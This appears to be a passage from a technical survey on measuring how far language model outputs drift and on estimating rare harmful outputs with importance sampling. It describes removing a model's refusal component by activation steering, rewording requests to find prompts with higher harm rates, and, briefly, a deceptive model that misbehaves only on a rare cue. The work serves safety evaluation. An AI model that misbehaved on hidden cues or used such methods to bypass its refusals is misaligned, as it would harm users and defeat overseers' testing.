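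The paper gives an example in which this goes wrong. The state x must stay at or above zero. The model predicts that a positive input u raises x at rate u, but in reality x falls at rate (1 + x)u. The calibration controller always uses the input −1, which in reality raises x, so every run is safe. For runs of length 1, starting points between 0 and 1, and α = 0.1, the calibrated margin is about 6.2. The new controller relies on the model, so when x is near zero it applies an input of at least 6.2 to raise x, but this drives x below zero. The model's error there is at least 12.3, twice the margin.

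To fix this, they update the controller in episodes and collect new calibration data under the current controller each time. They analyse how sensitive the system's path is to a change of controller and derive a budget for how much the model's error can grow in one update. The new margin has to cover the old error plus this budget. The budget's role is similar to that of the smoothness condition in conformal policy control, but it limits the growth of a physical error, whereas the cap limits changes in probability.

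The two guarantees also cover different spans of time. Conformal policy control limits the expected loss in each round. If each of 20 independent outputs is harmful with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one is harmful is 64 percent. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues calibrate on the largest error during a run, so the system stays safe throughout that run with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee applies to a single run, so with α = 0.05 the chance of at least one failure in ten runs could be as high as 50 percent.

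## Estimating the shift between real models

The distances in the medical example are easy to compute because the example has only four possible responses. A real language model can produce far more responses than anyone could list, so an operator has to estimate total variation distance (TV) from samples.

Counting how often each response appears does not work for long texts. Suppose a response involves 100 choices between two equally likely tokens, which gives about 10³⁰ possible responses. Two samples of a million responses each from this system will almost certainly have no response in common, so the estimated TV will be 1 although the true TV is 0. Collecting enough responses to fix this is impractical, because even testing whether two distributions over 100 binary choices are identical can take on the order of 2⁵⁰ samples, or about 10¹⁵, according to results cited in *Total Variation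 Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*.

### An estimator that uses probabilities

The problem becomes much easier if the operator can compute the probability of a given response under both systems. Let P and Q be their output distributions. Then

TV = the average, over draws x from P, of max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))

To see why, multiply each value by the probability P(x) of drawing x. This gives P(x) − Q(x) for outputs that are less probable under Q, and 0 for the others. The sum is the total probability lost in going from P to Q, which equals TV. Outputs that only Q can return never appear in the sample, but this causes no error because the total probability gained equals the total lost.

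In the medical example, let P be the reference distribution and Q the tilted one. A draw of A has the value 1 − 0.171/0.500 = 0.658, a draw of B has 0.07, and C and D have 0. The average is 0.50 × 0.658 + 0.30 × 0.07 = 0.350, as before.

Every value lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation is at most ½, and the standard error of an average over N draws is at most 1/(2√N). Hoeffding's inequality turns this range into a guarantee:

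probability of an error of ε or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2Nε²)

For an accuracy of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so N must be at least ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 responses. An accuracy of 0.05 requires 738. These numbers do not depend on the length of the responses or the size of the vocabulary. They are worst-case values. In the medical example, where the standard deviation is 0.31, about 3,700 responses would be enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

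### Small distances

An accuracy of 0.01 is of little use if the true TV is 0.001. For a standard error of 10 percent of that TV, the operator may need about 100,000 draws, because nearly all of them can have the value 0.

Anand, Benford and Guo, in *Linear Time Approximation of the TV Distance Between Product Distributions*, give an algorithm for approximating the total variation (TV) distance between two distributions, P and Q, whose outputs are made up of independent parts. The algorithm, which they found with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, picks P or Q by a coin toss and draws the parts from it one at a time. At each stage, it computes the absolute difference between the posterior probabilities of P and Q given only the parts drawn so far, which measures how strongly those parts favour one distribution over the other. This difference starts at 0, and its average at the end is exactly the TV distance.

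The estimator adds up the expected increase in the difference at each step, calculated before the next part is drawn. Its average is the same as that of a simpler estimator that records only the final difference, but its standard deviation is never larger than TV. A hundred runs therefore give a standard error of at most 10 percent of TV, however small TV is.

This limit depends on independence, which ensures that the remaining parts never make the distributions easier to tell apart than the whole output does. In a language model, one rare token can lead to completely different continuations, so the standard deviation of the average could be much larger, though the average would still be correct.

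### What limited access costs

*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* calculates how many queries it takes to estimate TV. Each query gives a system some text and asks about the next token. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, so its last column shows only relative sizes. Here n is the number of tokens in a response, ε is the accuracy, K is the largest number of possible next tokens, and σ is the relative error of the returned probabilities.

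| A query returns | Queries needed | For n = 500, K = 20, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities of all next tokens | n/ε² | 5 million |
| Probabilities with random errors | (n + n²σ²)/ε² | 5.9 million if σ = 0.019 |
| One sampled token | n²K/ε² | 50 billion |

The 1/ε² term is the number of responses, as in Hoeffding's inequality. With exact probabilities, each response takes n queries to each system, one per token.

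When the errors are random, the operator has to repeat each query and average the results. Multiplying the probabilities of the n tokens combines their errors, so the number of repeats at each position must grow in proportion to nσ², and the total number of queries over n positions in proportion to n²σ². When a query returns only one sampled token, K replaces σ², because a single token is a noisy estimate of the whole next-token distribution, with a relative variance of up to K − 1.

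The direct version of this method would need n²σ²/ε⁴ queries because it evaluates every response accurately. The paper reduces this number by evaluating most responses roughly and using a few accurate evaluations to correct the bias. No method can improve on the first bound by more than a constant factor. For sampled tokens, the best known lower bound is smaller by a factor of about n, so a better method may exist.

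In a synthetic test, reaching a typical error of 0.05 took about 600 times as many queries with sampled tokens as with exact probabilities. On real engines, a simple estimator based on sampled tokens recovered only a small part of the distance, even with 250,000 samples per response. Half of the responses contained a token with a probability of about 0.0008 or less, and estimating such a probability takes thousands of samples.

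### Two engines with the same weights

The paper's estimate of 0.586 between the engines vLLM and SGLang comes from 512 responses per engine, each 500 tokens long. The standard error from sampling is at most about 0.016. The measurement conditions affect the estimate much more than sampling error does.

- Length: in a separate run, the estimate rose from 0.541 at 500 tokens to 0.677 at 2,000.
- Truncation: with sampling from the 5, 20 or 100 most likely tokens, the estimates were 0.86, 0.59 and 0.45. At 20, about half of the distance came from responses containing a token that one engine had cut off.
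- Prompt: the estimate was 0.37 for a coding task and 0.59 for a story. The model was more certain of its tokens when writing code, and the engines disagreed less about such tokens.

The estimate also depends on how the operator computes the probabilities. Both engines have an interface for scoring a finished text, but it uses different code from text generation. This interface assigned zero probability to 37 percent of the responses that SGLang itself had just generated. The researchers instead made each engine generate the given text again, token by token, and recorded each token's probability.

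Random errors in the probabilities also inflate the estimate, so an engine can appear to differ from itself. Averaging repeated scores removes this effect. An operator should therefore measure the distance from an engine to itself first, and report the length, truncation, prompt and batch size with any result. Using more responses to reach an accuracy of 0.01 makes little sense if a different batch size would change the estimate by 0.2.

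### Samplers with a proven error

For simpler samplers, one can prove a limit on the deviation instead of measuring it. Sarkar's *Assessing the Quality of Samplers* studies library functions that draw from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a series of independent trials. These functions approximate factorials and logarithms to save time, so their output distribution differs slightly from the ideal one. Sarkar derives an upper bound on the TV between the two.

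A program that calls such a function many times can add up these bounds. If each call deviates by at most one in a billion, a million calls raise the probability of any failure by at most 0.001. Sarkar proposes that programs keep a running total and stop when it exceeds a set limit. The current bounds are loose, so a program may stop earlier than necessary.

### Importance sampling for rare harms

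A TV estimate that is accurate to 0.01 cannot detect a change in a risk of one in ten thousand, so the operator has to estimate rare harms directly. Doing this by sampling from the deployed model is slow. If a harmful response has a probability of 0.0001, estimating that probability with a standard error of 10 percent of its true value takes about a million draws.

Importance sampling, the reweighting by likelihood ratios introduced earlier, draws instead from a proposal, a distribution under which harm is more common. A harmful draw y counts as deployed(y)/proposal(y), the ratio of its two probabilities, and a harmless one as 0. The average is an unbiased estimate of the harm probability p. Its precision follows in three steps:

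1. The average square of a draw's value is the sum, over the harmful responses, of deployed(y)²/proposal(y).
2. Subtracting p² gives the variance of one draw.
3. Dividing by p² gives the relative variance. This is the chi-squared divergence from the proposal of the distribution of harmful responses, meaning the deployed model's distribution conditioned on harm.

The number of draws needed for a standard error of 10 percent is 100 times this divergence. The table compares three proposals for p = 0.0001.

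| Proposal | Chi-squared | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed model itself | 9,999 | 1 million |
| Harm has probability 0.2, with harmful responses in their original proportions | 4 | 400 |
| Harm has probability 0.2, but half of the original harm is almost missing | 25,000 | 2.5 million |

In the second row, every harmful draw has a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The variance of one draw is 0.2 × 0.0005² − 0.0001² = 0.00000004, which is 2,500 times smaller than for direct sampling.

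The third row has two kinds of harm, each with probability 0.00005 under the deployed model. The proposal returns the first kind with probability 0.2 and the second with probability only 0.00001. Four hundred draws will almost certainly contain none of the second kind, so the estimate will be about 0.00005, half the true value. Its apparent standard error will be only 10 percent, and nothing in the data will show that the second kind is missing.

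Good proposals are hard to find for long responses because small divergences in each part can multiply into a very large one, as in the soft best-of-n example.

### The Alignment Research Center's work on rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied an earlier version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). In that version, the model is deterministic, and the task is to estimate how often a random input makes it output a particular token.

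The experiments summarised in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Direct sampling would therefore almost always have returned an estimate of zero.

Two importance sampling methods use the model's gradients to find inputs that favour the target token. Activation extrapolation does not need to find such inputs. ARC's best version of it splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so 60,000 samples give 3.6 billion.

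Importance sampling was more accurate, but ARC points out that it fails when nobody can find an input that produces the rare output. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input that produces a given result is infeasible, but treating the bits as random gives that result a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Importance sampling could fail for a similar reason on a deceptive model that misbehaves only on a rare cue.

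These experiments covered only single tokens and inputs made of independent tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also studies single tokens. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, four successive steps with a probability of 1 percent each give a probability of one in 100 million.

### Tail risks of whole responses

Unlike ARC, Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed. Their proposal is the unsafe version of the model mentioned earlier, which they create by activation steering, or changing the model's internal state while it runs. For harmful requests, they partly remove the component of that state associated with refusal.

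Stronger steering makes harm more common, but it also moves the proposal away from the deployed model and can increase the variance. To limit this, the sampler can mix the steered and original probabilities at each token, which keeps every response possible. It can also steer only the first few tokens and let the original model write the rest, so that the later tokens have likelihood ratios of exactly 1. The researchers chose the settings using a tenth of the requests and used the same proposal for every request.

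On five models, importance sampling matched estimates from 10,000 direct samples per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also estimated rates of flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and it helped most where these behaviors were rare.

The estimates also identified risky prompts. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times and selected the version with the highest estimated risk. In 100 direct samples per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11 percent of the original requests and 61 percent of the selected rewordings.

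Estimates for many prompts can predict the worst case among new ones. If a share F of prompts has a risk at or below some threshold, the probability that at least one of m new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fᵐ. With F = 0.999 and 1,000 new prompts, this is 63 percent. Such predictions were accurate in a test, but the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both the estimation and test sets, so the test prompts were similar to those used for the estimates.

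The evidence is weakest for the rarest harms. The accuracy comparison excludes requests that produced no harmful response in 10,000 direct samples. Even ten harmful responses in 10,000 are compatible with a true probability between about 0.0005 and 0.0018. The paper reports some estimates below one in a billion, which 10,000 direct samples cannot check. The judge model can also make mistakes, and importance sampling reproduces them.

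Angell and colleagues need examples of the harm to choose their proposal, and these may be too rare to find. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead adjust the model's weights using a smooth training signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event. A penalty limits the change at each token and becomes stronger when a few draws begin to dominate the estimate.

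They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could verify independently, some as low as one in a billion. In the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even with training included. With 128 draws, 95 percent of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not to confirm that a risk has halved. The models were small, and the events in this setting were the appearance of particular tokens, which are much easier to define than harm.

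### What each level of access allows

An operator who sees only text can get a lower limit on TV by training a classifier to tell two systems apart. No classifier can be right more than (1 + TV)/2 of the time, so if one correctly identifies the source of 60 percent of new responses, TV is at least about 0.2, apart from sampling error. If the classifier fails, TV may still be large. The operator can estimate the probability of harm only by counting harmful responses. If N independent responses contain no harm, the probability is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence, so ruling out a risk of one in ten thousand requires about 30,000 responses with no harm.

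With token probabilities, the operator can estimate TV itself and reweight responses sampled from another model. That model could be an unsafe one the operator already has, but it may assign very low probabilities to some of the deployed model's harmful responses. With full weights, the operator can build a proposal distribution from the deployed model and control the inference engine and batch size.

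| Access | TV | Rare harms |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | A lower limit from a classifier | Direct counting, down to about 3/N |
| Token probabilities | An estimate within 0.01 from about 18,000 responses | Importance sampling with a separate model as the proposal |
| Full weights | The same estimate under controlled serving conditions | Importance sampling with a steered or retrained copy, or activation extrapolation |
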